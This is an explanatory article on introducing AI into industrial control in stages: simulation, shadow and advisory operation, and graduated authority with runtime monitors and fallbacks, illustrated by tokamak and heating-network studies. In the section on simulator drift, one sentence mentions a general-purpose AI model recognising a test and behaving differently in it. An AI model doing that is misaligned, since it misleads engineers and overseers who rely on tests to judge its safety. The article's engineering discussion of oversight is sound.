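# Introducing AI into industrial control in stages: simulation, advice and graduated authority

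## How are machines and plants controlled, and where does AI fit in?

Industrial control is the automatic running of physical processes and machines, from distillation columns and boilers to milling machines. Most of it uses simple feedback rules that engineers understand thoroughly. Companies and research groups now want to add artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that learns its behaviour from data or trial and error. A wrong output can overfill a vessel or break a spindle, so engineers seldom connect such software to a working plant straight away. They usually test it in simulation, then let it observe the real plant, then advise the operators, and finally act, at first within narrow limits. How much each step achieves depends on the plant's existing control and protection systems.

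### One control loop

Suppose a boiler draws water from a tank at a varying rate, and a valve on the tank's inlet pipe lets more in. The operator wants the tank 60% full, a target called the setpoint. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and adjusts the valve opening. The valve opening is called the manipulated variable, and it is the only thing the controller changes directly. More inflow raises the level, the sensor measures the rise, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call the physical part (tank, pipes, water) the plant.

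In its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems, NIST, the US standards institute, describes larger systems as assemblies of many such loops. It distinguishes three modes of control. In closed-loop control, the plant's response feeds back to the controller. Open-loop control follows established settings. In manual mode, people do everything.

The commonest rule inside the controller is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With *e* for the error, the setpoint minus the measured level, it reads:

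valve opening = base opening + Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

If Kp is 2, each percentage point of error moves the valve by two points. Suppose the boiler starts drawing more water, and the valve must be ten points further open than its base opening for inflow to match outflow. With the first term alone, the level sinks to 55% and stays there, because it takes a constant error of five points to keep the valve at that opening. The second term adds up the error over time and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. The third reacts to how fast the error changes. Engineers often leave it out when controlling tank levels, because ripples on the surface would make the valve jerk about. Three numbers determine the controller's behaviour, and an engineer can use them to predict fairly well what the loop will do.

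PID control has no forecast of the plant and handles one variable at a time. That is awkward in a distillation column, where a change of heat at the bottom alters the product at the top some time later. Plants of this kind often use model-predictive control. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, describe it as an optimisation problem that the controller solves again and again over a moving horizon. The controller starts from the latest estimate of the plant's state and uses a mathematical model to predict the next N steps for a candidate series of moves. For the tank, it could look for the series with the lowest value of

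J = Σ [ q · (predicted level − setpoint)² + s · (valve opening − steady opening)² ]

summed over the N steps, while the level must stay between, say, 20% and 90%. The weights q and s express how much a level error matters compared with a large valve movement. The controller carries out only the first move of the best series, measures again and solves the problem afresh. Limits enter the calculation explicitly, which PID control cannot offer. The price is dependence on the model, and models are expensive to build. Old plant data are not always a cure: as Himmel and colleagues point out, they may no longer represent the plant after fouling, ageing or redesign.

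Large plants layer these methods. Himmel and colleagues describe a hierarchy with an economic optimiser at the top, which picks the most profitable setpoints every few hours or days. Model-predictive control in the middle works towards those setpoints, and PID loops at the bottom act on the equipment within seconds. The tank's 60% setpoint may therefore come from another computer rather than an operator.

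### The computers that run the loops

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. NIST lists PID control among its functions, along with logic, timing and counting. A distributed control system (DCS) connects many local controllers on one site, such as a refinery. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to the controllers and collects data from them, and operators monitor the process on screens.

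Machine tools use computer numerical control (CNC). The controller reads a part program, which lists tool positions, spindle speeds and feed rates. It then calculates the path between the positions and closes a fast position loop around the motor of each axis. Unlike the setpoint of a tank, which may stay the same for days, the setpoint on a milling machine changes constantly, and even an error lasting a fraction of a second is cut into the metal.

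The existing controller is whatever runs the plant before AI is introduced, including an operator working by hand. The AI has to perform better than this controller, which many designs also keep as a backup that can take over again.

### Why protection stands apart from control

Ordinary control keeps a plant near its setpoints, and separate layers act when it fails. On the tank, an alarm at 80% alerts the operator. An interlock, a fixed rule that stops or prevents an action under dangerous conditions, blocks the inlet pump from starting above 85%. At 95%, a safety instrumented system shuts the inlet using its own sensor, logic and valve. NIST notes that such a system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so it keeps working if they fail. Some newer products combine control and safety functions, but the safety part must still meet the same international standard.

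Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains the separation. HSE treats failure of the process control system as one way an accident can begin, and does not count the system as protection against that accident. It also assumes that, even in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. Safety functions must meet a graded reliability target, the safety integrity level (SIL), that does not apply to ordinary control.

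The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the 2005 explosion at a fuel depot north of London, describes layers of protection that existed but did not work. Petrol was flowing into Tank 912 on a December night when the level gauge stuck at 03:05. Three alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none could sound, and the control room staff habitually relied on alarms. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded about half an hour later. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

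Three alarms that rely on the same gauge count as one layer of protection, and the other layer was lost because of an untested assumption about a padlock. The board that investigated the disaster recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined how fuel sites had applied LOPA, which credits each barrier only with what it can achieve independently of the others.

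The same test applies to AI. A learning controller in charge of filling Tank 912 would have received the same frozen reading. A model that compared the level with the pipeline flow might have detected the mismatch, but only if it had the flow data. Even the staff had too little information about incoming fuel. Such a warning would have been useful, but the tank would still have needed a working switch.

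### The places AI can occupy

AI can do six jobs in a plant, and the risk depends more on the job than on the algorithm. Prediction carries the least risk. In their joint guidance on AI in industrial systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, give the example of a model that forecasts generator failures 30 days ahead. If the forecast is wrong, the plant may replace a part too early. The next step is advice, where the AI recommends a setpoint or a repair and a person decides.

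In its third job, the AI chooses setpoints itself and the existing loops carry them out. On the tank, it could change the setpoint to 70% before an expected peak in steam demand, while PID control still moved the valve. In its fourth job, the AI moves the valve directly, so any error reaches the equipment without a conventional loop in between. Himmel and colleagues describe learned functions that replace a controller outright, or that imitate one whose calculations are too slow for small on-site hardware.

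A fifth job for AI is writing control code. The AI may never act directly on the running plant, but the PLC program it drafts keeps running long after the AI has finished. Engineers can read and test this code before they load it, which they cannot do with a live decision, but they can also miss a fault that then stays in the plant for years.

The last job is to perform a safety function, such as deciding when the inlet must shut. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. HSE was already cautious about learning systems in guidance written when parts of the main functional-safety standard were still in draft. It called their use for direct process control "novel" and noted that expert systems normally supported operators. The guidance shows that the advisory role is much older than today's models,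 though it should not be read as HSE's current view.

CISA and ASD's ACSC mainly distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which influences control directly. They warn that with active AI, problems can escalate before operators notice. They advise plants to limit active control that has no human in the loop.

### Three kinds of AI

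A model trained for one task learns a fixed relation, such as the link between vibration readings and bearing wear, from examples. Engineers can test it on records it was not trained on. Its output is a number or a label, and it affects the plant only through the people or systems that use that output.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error which actions maximise its total numerical reward. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt after training in simulation. Every 180 seconds, it received the storage temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and operating state of the equipment. It then chose one of three settings for each of four units (two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store),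 giving 81 possible combinations. The reward combined operating costs with penalties for problems such as missed temperature targets and frequent starts.

How this controller was connected to the plant matters as much as how it learned. It worked at the supervisory level, while the PLC continued to handle pumps, valves and local temperature control. A rule prevented it from switching off a heat and power unit within three hours of starting it. When the buffer store's temperature left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rule-based control took over until the temperature recovered. The network ran stably, though clearly less well than in simulation.

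General-purpose AI means mainly large language models, and agents built on them, that were not trained for one specific control task. An agent can read manuals, compare alarms and write code, so a single system could do several of the six jobs. Engineers can list 81 combinations, but they cannot list everything an agent might output. Developers usually build some randomness into its answers, and it can make false statements that sound plausible. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models closer to the equipment and language models mostly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant.

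### The stages

The usual sequence has five stages, which differ in who acts on the plant.

| Stage | Who acts | What can be harmed | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI, on a model of the plant | Nothing physical | Whether the AI can do the task at all, and how it handles simulated faults |
| Shadow mode | The existing controller; a log records the AI's proposals | Very little, if the AI can only read data | How the AI copes with real sensors, and where it disagrees with current practice |
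| Advisory mode | A person, who accepts or rejects each proposal | Plant and product, if the person accepts bad advice | Whether operators find the advice usable, and what follows when they take it |
| Limited closed-loop control | The AI, within narrow limits | Product and equipment, within the range those limits allow | How the plant responds to the AI's own actions, and whether handing back control works |
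| Wider authority | The AI, over more variables, wider ranges or longer periods | More of the plant, for longer | How the AI performs through rare events, seasons and wear |

The AI's authority grows in the last two rows. Authority covers which variables the AI may change, how far, how fast, when and for how long. Stage gates are written conditions that the AI must meet before it moves to the next stage. From the fourth stage, a runtime monitor checks the AI's actions or the plant's state and can block the AI. A simpler, already trusted fallback controller takes over when the AI stops or leaves its limits. In Darmstadt, the temperature limits served as the monitor and the rule-based control as the fallback. Some projects stop permanently at advice, while Google took its data-centre cooling from advice to direct control.

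The sequence extends ordinary plant commissioning. When engineers install a new control loop, they test the program on a bench, check the sensor and valve wiring, leave the loop in manual while they compare readings, and then switch to automatic with tight limits on the output. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell plants to integrate AI as they would any other new system, first on test infrastructure, then on realistic non-production equipment with hardware in the loop, and only then in production, but they do not mention shadow mode.

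An AI controller needs a longer period of watching and advising than a PID loop because its behaviour in untested conditions is harder to predict. A PID loop has three tuning parameters, so an engineer can reason from the conditions tested to those not tested. A neural network may have many thousands, and good behaviour on one batch of feedstock is weaker evidence of how it will behave on another. Testing may also have to resume after the AI has been given wide authority. Lademann and colleagues note that worn equipment, added components or a new electricity tariff may force engineers to adapt the simulation and retrain the controller. The retrained controller is in effect a new one, so evidence gathered on the old one only partly applies to it.

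## What can simulation show before AI touches the machine?

A simulator is a program that calculates how a plant would respond to a controller's actions. A reinforcement-learning controller has to try many bad actions before it finds good ones, and in a simulator those attempts use only computing time. Engineers can then test the trained controller on events they would never cause deliberately, such as a pump failure at full load. The results are reliable only as far as the simulator matches the plant, which is hard to check when the controller may run the plant in ways nobody has recorded.

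### Building and checking a simulator

For the boiler's feed tank, a single equation contains most of the physics:

A · dh/dt = inflow − outflow

Here A is the area of the tank's base and h is the depth of the water. Models like this, called first-principles models, are based on the conservation of mass and energy and on known laws of heat and chemistry. Himmel and colleagues write that these models usually need few measurements and, under suitable assumptions, still hold in conditions outside the records. But developing one for a large site with many connected processes is often impractical.

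A data-based model uses plant records instead of equations to learn how outputs follow inputs. It takes less expert labour, and engineers can retrain it when the process changes, but it is less reliable outside the recorded conditions. The existing controller's actions also affect the records, which can lead to wrong predictions. On the tank, PID control opens the valve when the level falls, so low levels and wide valve openings appear together in the log. A model fitted carelessly to that log could predict that opening the valve empties the tank. Engineers can avoid this by moving the valve independently of the level for a while, but Himmel and colleagues point out that experiments to collect new data often mean stopping production. A hybrid model combines both approaches. For the tank, it would keep the equation and use a learned curve to relate the valve opening to the inflow.

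A digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant that engineers keep up to date with the plant's measurements, though people use the term loosely. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes virtual replicas linked to physical robots and used for monitoring, generating data and training. In laboratory robotics, *TwinBridge* (2026) discusses twins that researchers reconstruct from a specific physical scene and use as training environments. A twin differs from an ordinary simulator mainly in being kept up to date. When a heat exchanger fouls, for example, engineers can update the twin's heat-transfer figure. Updating cannot add an effect that the model lacks, and it can hide the omission if changes to other parameters compensate for the missing effect.

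To validate a simulator, engineers can feed it recorded inputs that they did not use for fitting and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. They can also connect the existing controller to the simulator and check whether the loop behaves as it does in the plant. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma, a hot electrically charged gas, with magnetic fields. The team took the simulator's coefficients from recorded experiments, with a new set for every 10 milliseconds, and ran the machine's own PID rule on it. In one of the two experiments they compared, the real plasma had only oscillated, but the simulated plasma tended to swing far off or escape control. The match improved after they rescaled the position signal, by 2.6 in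 one experiment and 2.3 in the other, and added measurement noise. Because they chose these values separately for each experiment, the match is weaker evidence that the simulator would reproduce a new one. A match under PID control also does not show how accurate the simulator is in conditions that only the AI would create.

### From normal operation to real hardware

Testing usually begins under normal conditions, with ordinary loads and setpoints and healthy equipment. The existing controller should run the same scenarios, since an error of two percentage points may be excellent or poor depending on how well that controller does. The next tests add disturbances, such as the tank's boiler suddenly drawing twice as much water, or a drop in supply pressure that makes the same valve opening let in less.

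A few hand-picked test scenarios can miss conditions where a controller fails, so it helps to spread the tests systematically. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a controller to start up a plasma in a simulation of the EAST tokamak. They then tested it on 1,024 combinations of targets for 11 variables. In 58% of cases it held the plasma in the required type of configuration to the end of the run. Most failures came at high plasma currents. The success rate was above 70% for current targets below 300 kiloamperes and 28% for those above. An engineer could use such results to decide where a controller may operate first. The team believes, though, that the region where failures concentrate may be physically unreachable for any controller. The tests also ran on the same simulator used for training, so an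 error in the simulator would affect both.

After simulating disturbances, engineers simulate faults. A sensor can freeze, drift, stop reporting or report late, and a valve can stick or move slowly. Even a well-trained controller would fail if it relied only on a level gauge that froze, as the one at Buncefield did, so the test has to include the rest of the system. Engineers check whether the runtime monitor detects that flow and level disagree, whether the fallback controller can work without the gauge, and whether the independent switch still shuts the inlet.

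Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. The AI runs on the computer it will use in the plant, connected to a real PLC with the production program. A real-time simulator produces the sensor signals and receives the valve commands. This exposes errors that a software-only test easily misses. For example, the AI may be set up to receive the level in metres while the PLC sends a percentage, or a calculation that took no simulated time may take half a second on the plant's computer. Engineers can also unplug the AI and check that the PLC returns to PID control without a jump in the valve position. The physical process is still simulated, so this test is no better than the earlier ones at revealing a wrong model of the valve.

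### What one step of delay can do

A small example shows how much can depend on an omitted detail. Let x be the error, the distance from the setpoint, and u the AI's action. In the simulator,

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

and the AI has learned the rule u = −1.2x. It overcorrects slightly, so the error changes sign and shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The real plant applies every action one step late, perhaps because the valve is slow or the network holds back the command. There the equation is

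x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2x(t−1)

Suppose the error is zero until a disturbance pushes it to 10 at step 0.

| Step | Error in simulation | Error on the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −25.5 |

At step 1 the first correction has not yet reached the plant, so the AI still measures an error of 10 and orders the same correction again. The first correction brings the error to −2, and the second, by then unnecessary, drives it to −14. Substituting λ^t for the error at step t gives λ² − λ + 1.2 = 0. Both roots are complex with magnitude √1.2, or about 1.095, so the oscillation grows by about 10% a step until the valve reaches its end stop or an interlock intervenes.

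Repeating the simulated test a thousand times would not have revealed the problem. A hardware-in-the-loop test would reveal a delay in the network or the PLC, but not one in the valve or the pipes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a milder case on a real machine. The controller followed its targets on the tokamak, but with persistent errors. It tracked them noticeably better in simulation, where the signals were smoother and the model had no actuator delays.

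### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training makes such mismatches more likely, because it searches for whatever scores best in the simulator, including behaviour that works only there. In the example above, training for speed alone would produce u = −x, which removes the error in one step in the simulator but makes it oscillate for ever on the delayed plant. If a simulator leaves out valve wear, training may produce an AI that moves the valve constantly.

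Choosing a controller by its simulated score also introduces bias. The score reflects the controller's true performance plus the simulator's error, which can raise or lower the score. The best scorer among thousands of candidates tends to be one whose score the error raised, so engineers should expect it to perform worse on the plant than in simulation.

Engineers often respond with domain randomisation. Each training run draws values for uncertain quantities, such as delays, friction and sensor noise, from a range, and the AI has to do well across the whole range. In the example, half the runs could include the delay. Under a rule u = −kx, each step without the delay multiplies the size of the error by |1 − k|. With the delay, each step multiplies it by about √k on average if k is above 0.25. Choosing k = 0.4 gives factors of 0.60 without the delay and 0.63 with it, so the error dies out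 in both cases. However, on the plant without delay, this is slower than the original rule, which had a factor of 0.2. Very wide ranges can make a controller too sluggish to be worth installing, and randomisation covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary.

A separate test simulator, which the AI never trains on, can reveal whether a controller exploits errors in the training simulator. It helps only where the two simulators have different errors, so it works best if another team builds it from other data. If both omit the delay, the controller u = −1.2x will pass in both.

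The simulator and the real machine can also diverge after testing. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerators, distinguishes modelling errors from drift, in which temperature, radiation damage or mechanical settling changes the real system while the simulator stays the same. Operators can refit the simulator to new measurements or train the AI further on a small amount of real data. Neither remedy helps if a general-purpose AI model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Simulated successes, however many, are evidence of the plant's reliability only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

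### The tokamak experiment

People in this debate often cite an experiment on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to command all 19 of the machine's control coils 10,000 times a second. Normally several controllers share this work, and redesigning them for each new plasma shape takes engineers considerable effort. The task also leaves little room for error, because a vertically stretched plasma drifts up or down at an accelerating rate unless the coils correct it.

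The simulator combined circuit equations for the coils and vessel with the balance of forces in the plasma, but did not model how heat and current spread through it. To compensate, the team varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between training runs, within ranges taken from past experiments, and hid the values from the network. They added delays and noise to the simulated sensors, and delays and voltage offsets to the power supplies. They stopped a run and imposed a large penalty when it entered regions where they knew the simulator was poor, so the network learned to avoid them. Because a power supply could stick at zero output when the current in a coil changed direction, they also penalized currents near zero, and the network learned to apply more voltage at the crossing. Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and generally took one to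 three days.

On TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network at a preset time. The team did not adjust the network after training. In the basic test, the network raised the plasma current, stretched and moved the plasma, and returned it to a state suitable for shutdown. Over 0.9 seconds, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape; the targets were 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. The method that reconstructs the plasma's edge is typically accurate to about 1 cm. In other runs the network produced more difficult shapes, and in one it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

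These results show that a simulator with known gaps can be good enough to train a controller for a fast, unstable machine, but not that the controller is safe. Degrave and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of plasma control. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. They also decline to predict how the method would perform on other kinds of devices.

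Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) measured the gap directly in follow-up work on TCV, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. They gave one controller a stricter reward for holding a simple shape and compared it with two others.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
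| Updated training with stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by almost a quarter on the real machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance that day was near the edge of the range used in training, where this controller may have been less robust. Chance may also have played a part, because the comparison uses only one TCV run per controller. In a harder shape, the stricter reward did reduce the error on the machine, from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, but the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover.

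Another group has since given a neural network less direct control of the coils. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) name transfer from simulation and machine protection as concerns about reinforcement learning. On TCV, their network calculates target currents, while classical controllers produce those currents and keep the plasma stable. In a process plant, the equivalent is an AI that chooses setpoints for existing PID loops.

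### Transfer to other machines

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested simulator-trained controllers on a larger tokamak in San Diego. In the first session, one controller kept the plasma centred, but under stronger heating than in the reference case the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. For the second session, the team trained new controllers with a different treatment of temperature and density. Across 11 experiments, these kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm in most cases, and changes in heating no longer visibly disturbed the plasma's centre. One important point of the magnetic field was still typically about 4 cm off vertically. The team attributes the limit on precision mostly to differences between the simulated and real plasma. None of the controllers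 needed tuning on the machine, but the team trained the second, better set after the first session there.

Subbotin and colleagues also propose that operators could treat the randomised ranges as the definition of normal operation and activate machine protection whenever the plasma leaves them. This would turn a training assumption into a limit on the AI's authority, provided that sensors can detect in time when the plant has crossed it.

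On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator rebuilt from one experiment and tested it on a simulator rebuilt from another. Its time-weighted error was about twice that of PID control, though it used about a third less voltage. After they added an integral term, the part of PID control that removes a constant error, the time-weighted error fell to less than half that of PID. On the machine itself, the reinforcement-learning controller took over in more than ten experiments and kept the plasma stable during its allotted windows, one of which lasted 200 milliseconds. In seven experiments that the team calls representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, similar to PID control, with less demand on the coil.

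Tokamaks are in some ways well suited to simulation. Their magnetic behaviour follows well-established equations, and each experiment is short and starts under a conventional controller. A chemical plant, by contrast, may run for months while its equipment fouls and its raw materials vary. *The Robot Data Factory* holds that simulation alone cannot show that a robot is fit for a process, and that real trials must check whether its simulated performance carries over. The heating network in Darmstadt is closer to ordinary industry, and its AI also fell short of its simulated results. Because conventional control remained in place around the AI, an error in the simulator was more likely to raise costs than to damage equipment.

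## What do shadow and advisory operation reveal, and what do they miss?

In both shadow and advisory mode, the AI receives real measurements instead of simulated ones, so it has to cope with the plant's noise, faults and raw materials. But nobody acts on its proposals in shadow mode, and in advisory mode a person decides which ones to carry out, so neither stage shows how the plant behaves when the AI controls it continuously.

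### Running a shadow trial

Engineers first copy the plant's live measurements to the AI over a one-way connection, because even one writable address could let the AI act on the plant. For the boiler's feed tank, the data would include the level, inflow, steam demand and valve position. The AI calculates a proposal as often as it would in service, and a log stores it beside the action the existing controller took at the same moment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) adds a safety model that predicts the cost of both actions, and the log keeps the difference. Engineers also need to record how long each calculation took and which version of the AI made it.

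If an AI remembers its past actions, engineers need to tell it which action the plant actually received, or its proposals in shadow mode can keep growing. Suppose the AI has an integral term, and an operator who runs the tank by hand is content to leave the level at 59.5% instead of 60%. In service, the AI's growing correction would close the gap, but in shadow mode nobody carries it out, so the gap remains and the AI proposes opening the valve further until it proposes a fully open valve.

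Reviewers then compare the two sets of actions. A disagreement is not necessarily a mistake, and an AI that always matched the existing controller would not be worth installing. Reviewers can start with the largest differences and every case where the two would have moved the valve in opposite directions. Sometimes the operator had information the AI lacked, for instance that a fitter was working on the pipe. Other cases reveal an error in the AI or a recurring fault in the existing controller.

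The trial ends when the AI meets a condition that the engineers set beforehand. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes a defence system that keeps altering an industrial control system to make it harder to attack, and plans 14 days in shadow mode at each new kind of site. The system may begin making changes once the error of its digital twin has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. An example in Bista requires the predicted risk to stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replayed data. These figures are design choices, and a 14-day trial can miss seasonal problems, such as frozen pipes if it runs in June. The *BALLAST* condition also tests only how well the twin predicts the plant while the defence is making no changes.

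*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) uses "shadow mode" differently, for a learning agent that takes control wherever it predicts it will do better than the existing controller. That agent acts on the system, so anyone who reads that an AI "ran in shadow mode" should check whether its outputs reached the equipment.

### What the log reveals

Simulated sensors fail only in the ways somebody programmed. In shadow operation, a real level gauge may read zero while a technician calibrates it, and the AI will then propose opening the valve fully. The proposal is only logged, so it does no harm, and engineers can correct the error before the AI has any authority.

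Engineers can also find unfamiliar conditions by comparing the live readings in the log with the ranges used in training. If steam demand is outside its training range for a tenth of the trial, the simulated tests give little evidence of how the AI would perform during a tenth of the plant's working hours. Timestamps show delays, such as a level reading that reaches the AI eight seconds late because it passes through the plant's database first. Absurd proposals are the easiest to find, because a simple search will pick out a valve opening of 130% or a valve that would swing between its end stops every second.

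### The response nobody observes

All these faults concern what goes into the AI and what comes out. How the plant would respond to its actions is a separate matter, and a shadow trial contains no such responses. Take again the plant without delay from the simulation example, with error x and action u:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The existing controller uses u = −0.5x, and the AI proposes u = −2.2x. A disturbance has just pushed the error to 10.

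| Step | Error in shadow mode | Existing controller's action | AI's proposal | Error if the AI were in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −5.00 | −22.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | −2.50 | −11.00 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | −1.25 | −5.50 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.63 | −2.75 | −17.3 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.31 | −1.38 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.16 | −0.69 | −24.9 |

In shadow mode, the existing controller halves the error at every step, so deviations stay small. Every action the AI proposes has the right sign, and the gap between its action and the controller's shrinks along with the error. With the AI in control, the equation becomes x(t+1) = −1.2x(t). The error changes sign and grows by 20% at each step, and by step 5 the plant is in a state that does not appear in the shadow log.

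A reviewer would notice that the AI reacts more than four times as strongly as the existing controller, but could not tell from that alone whether the AI would stabilize the plant. Under a rule u = −kx, the error dies out whenever k lies between 0 and 2. An AI with k = 1.8 would have proposed −18 at step 0 instead of −22, and the plant would have settled. An engineer needs the plant's equation to know that the limit is 2. For a real plant, that means relying on a model again, with the weaknesses of simulation.

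Results obtained without executing a controller's actions can still be accurate. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) gives an example from robotics. The researchers fed recorded demonstrations to a trained controller and calculated a correction factor from the movements it proposed, without executing them. They then ran the controller for five episodes per task and got a factor within 0.05 of the earlier value. The controller had learned from demonstrations, so it probably stayed close to situations the recordings covered. The team still needed closed-loop runs to confirm the match.

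### Estimating a new controller from old data

Statistical methods can sometimes supply the missing results. Off-policy evaluation, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines its aim, uses data collected under one policy to estimate the value of another. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions. A standard method gives each record a weight:

estimated value = (1/n) · Σ [ P_new(a given s) / P_old(a given s) ] · r

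In each of the n records, s is the situation, a is the action taken and r is the result. The weight is the new policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the old policy's.

Suppose the old policy for the tank chooses at random, opening the valve a little in 80% of cases and wide in 20%. In 100 records, the 80 small openings score 5 points on average and the 20 wide ones score 8. To estimate the average score of a new policy that always opens the valve wide, we weight each small opening by 0 and each wide one by 1/0.2, or 5. The estimate is 20 × 5 × 8 / 100 = 8, which is correct even though nobody ran the new policy.

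The method works only if the old policy gives a probability above zero to every action the new one might choose, a condition that *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls full support. If the old policy never opened the valve wide, every weight is 0 and so is the estimate, whether opening it wide would have helped or flooded the boiler house. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that the log has no information about the results of actions the old policy never chose.

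Results are also unreliable for actions the old policy rarely took. If it opened the valve wide in 1% of cases, each of those records is weighted a hundredfold, so a few lucky outcomes can determine the result. Long sequences of decisions, which are common in control, add to the problem. If the old policy has a 50% chance of matching the new one at each step, it will match 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts.

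Most plant controllers are a poor source of data for this purpose. A PID loop is deterministic, so the same measurements and settings always produce the same action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing support, in which existing methods become severely ineffective. In the example above, the existing controller always chooses −0.5x and the AI always chooses −2.2x, so no record receives any weight except at zero error.

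Online services avoid the problem by choosing partly at random. YouTube logs each recommendation with the probability of its selection, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A plant can add small random movements to its valve, which would help engineers judge a rule such as −0.6x. However, few plant managers would allow random movements four times the normal size.

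Researchers have also looked for substitutes for randomness. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses cases near the point where a fixed rule switches actions. On the tank, that would mean comparing moments just above and just below the level at which a pump starts, which reveals little about other levels. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) draws on data from several domains. The ranking study uses the randomness of users' clicks, for which a valve has no obvious equivalent. Engineers could also leave out the situations without support, but *DOLCE* (2025) warns that this typically changes the population that the estimate describes. For a plant, the estimate would then cover mainly situations where the two controllers act alike, although the AI is being installed for the situations where they differ.

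### Replaying old batches: the "advisor mode" study

A model can also predict the missing responses. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, did this for a machine that loosens and moistens tobacco in a cigarette factory. Dried tobacco tumbles through a rotating drum for about five to eight minutes while nozzles spray steam and water and a fan circulates hot air. The study's targets were an air temperature of 66.5 °C and tobacco leaving the drum at 58.5 °C with 18.2% moisture. The model-predictive controller updated its model after every measurement and could adjust five variables, including the water flow and two valves.

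Live experiments are often infeasible in such a factory, so the team tested the controller by replaying production records, which they call "advisor mode". No operator received any advice. The records had one reading per second, and the team used 32 batches to build the initial model and 16 others for the test. At each step, the controller recommended an action based on the recorded state, and its model predicted the next state. The program then moved to the next recorded state regardless of the prediction. A recommendation could differ from the operator's recorded action by at most 10%, or by 1% of the variable's range if that was larger.

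The team judged the results by the process capability index, Cpk, which expresses how comfortably a product stays within its specification:

Cpk = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

If moisture had to stay within one percentage point of 18.2%, and averaged exactly 18.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5, Cpk would be 0.67. A common benchmark for a capable process is 1.33. In the recorded batches, the median Cpk for outlet moisture was well below 1. The values predicted under the AI's recommendations gave a clearly higher Cpk for all three variables.

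This comparison is between measurements and forecasts. Forecasts leave out the noise and disturbances that would have followed, so they tend to vary less than measurements. Less variation raises Cpk even if the controller improves nothing. Running the operators' recorded actions through the same model would have given a fairer baseline.

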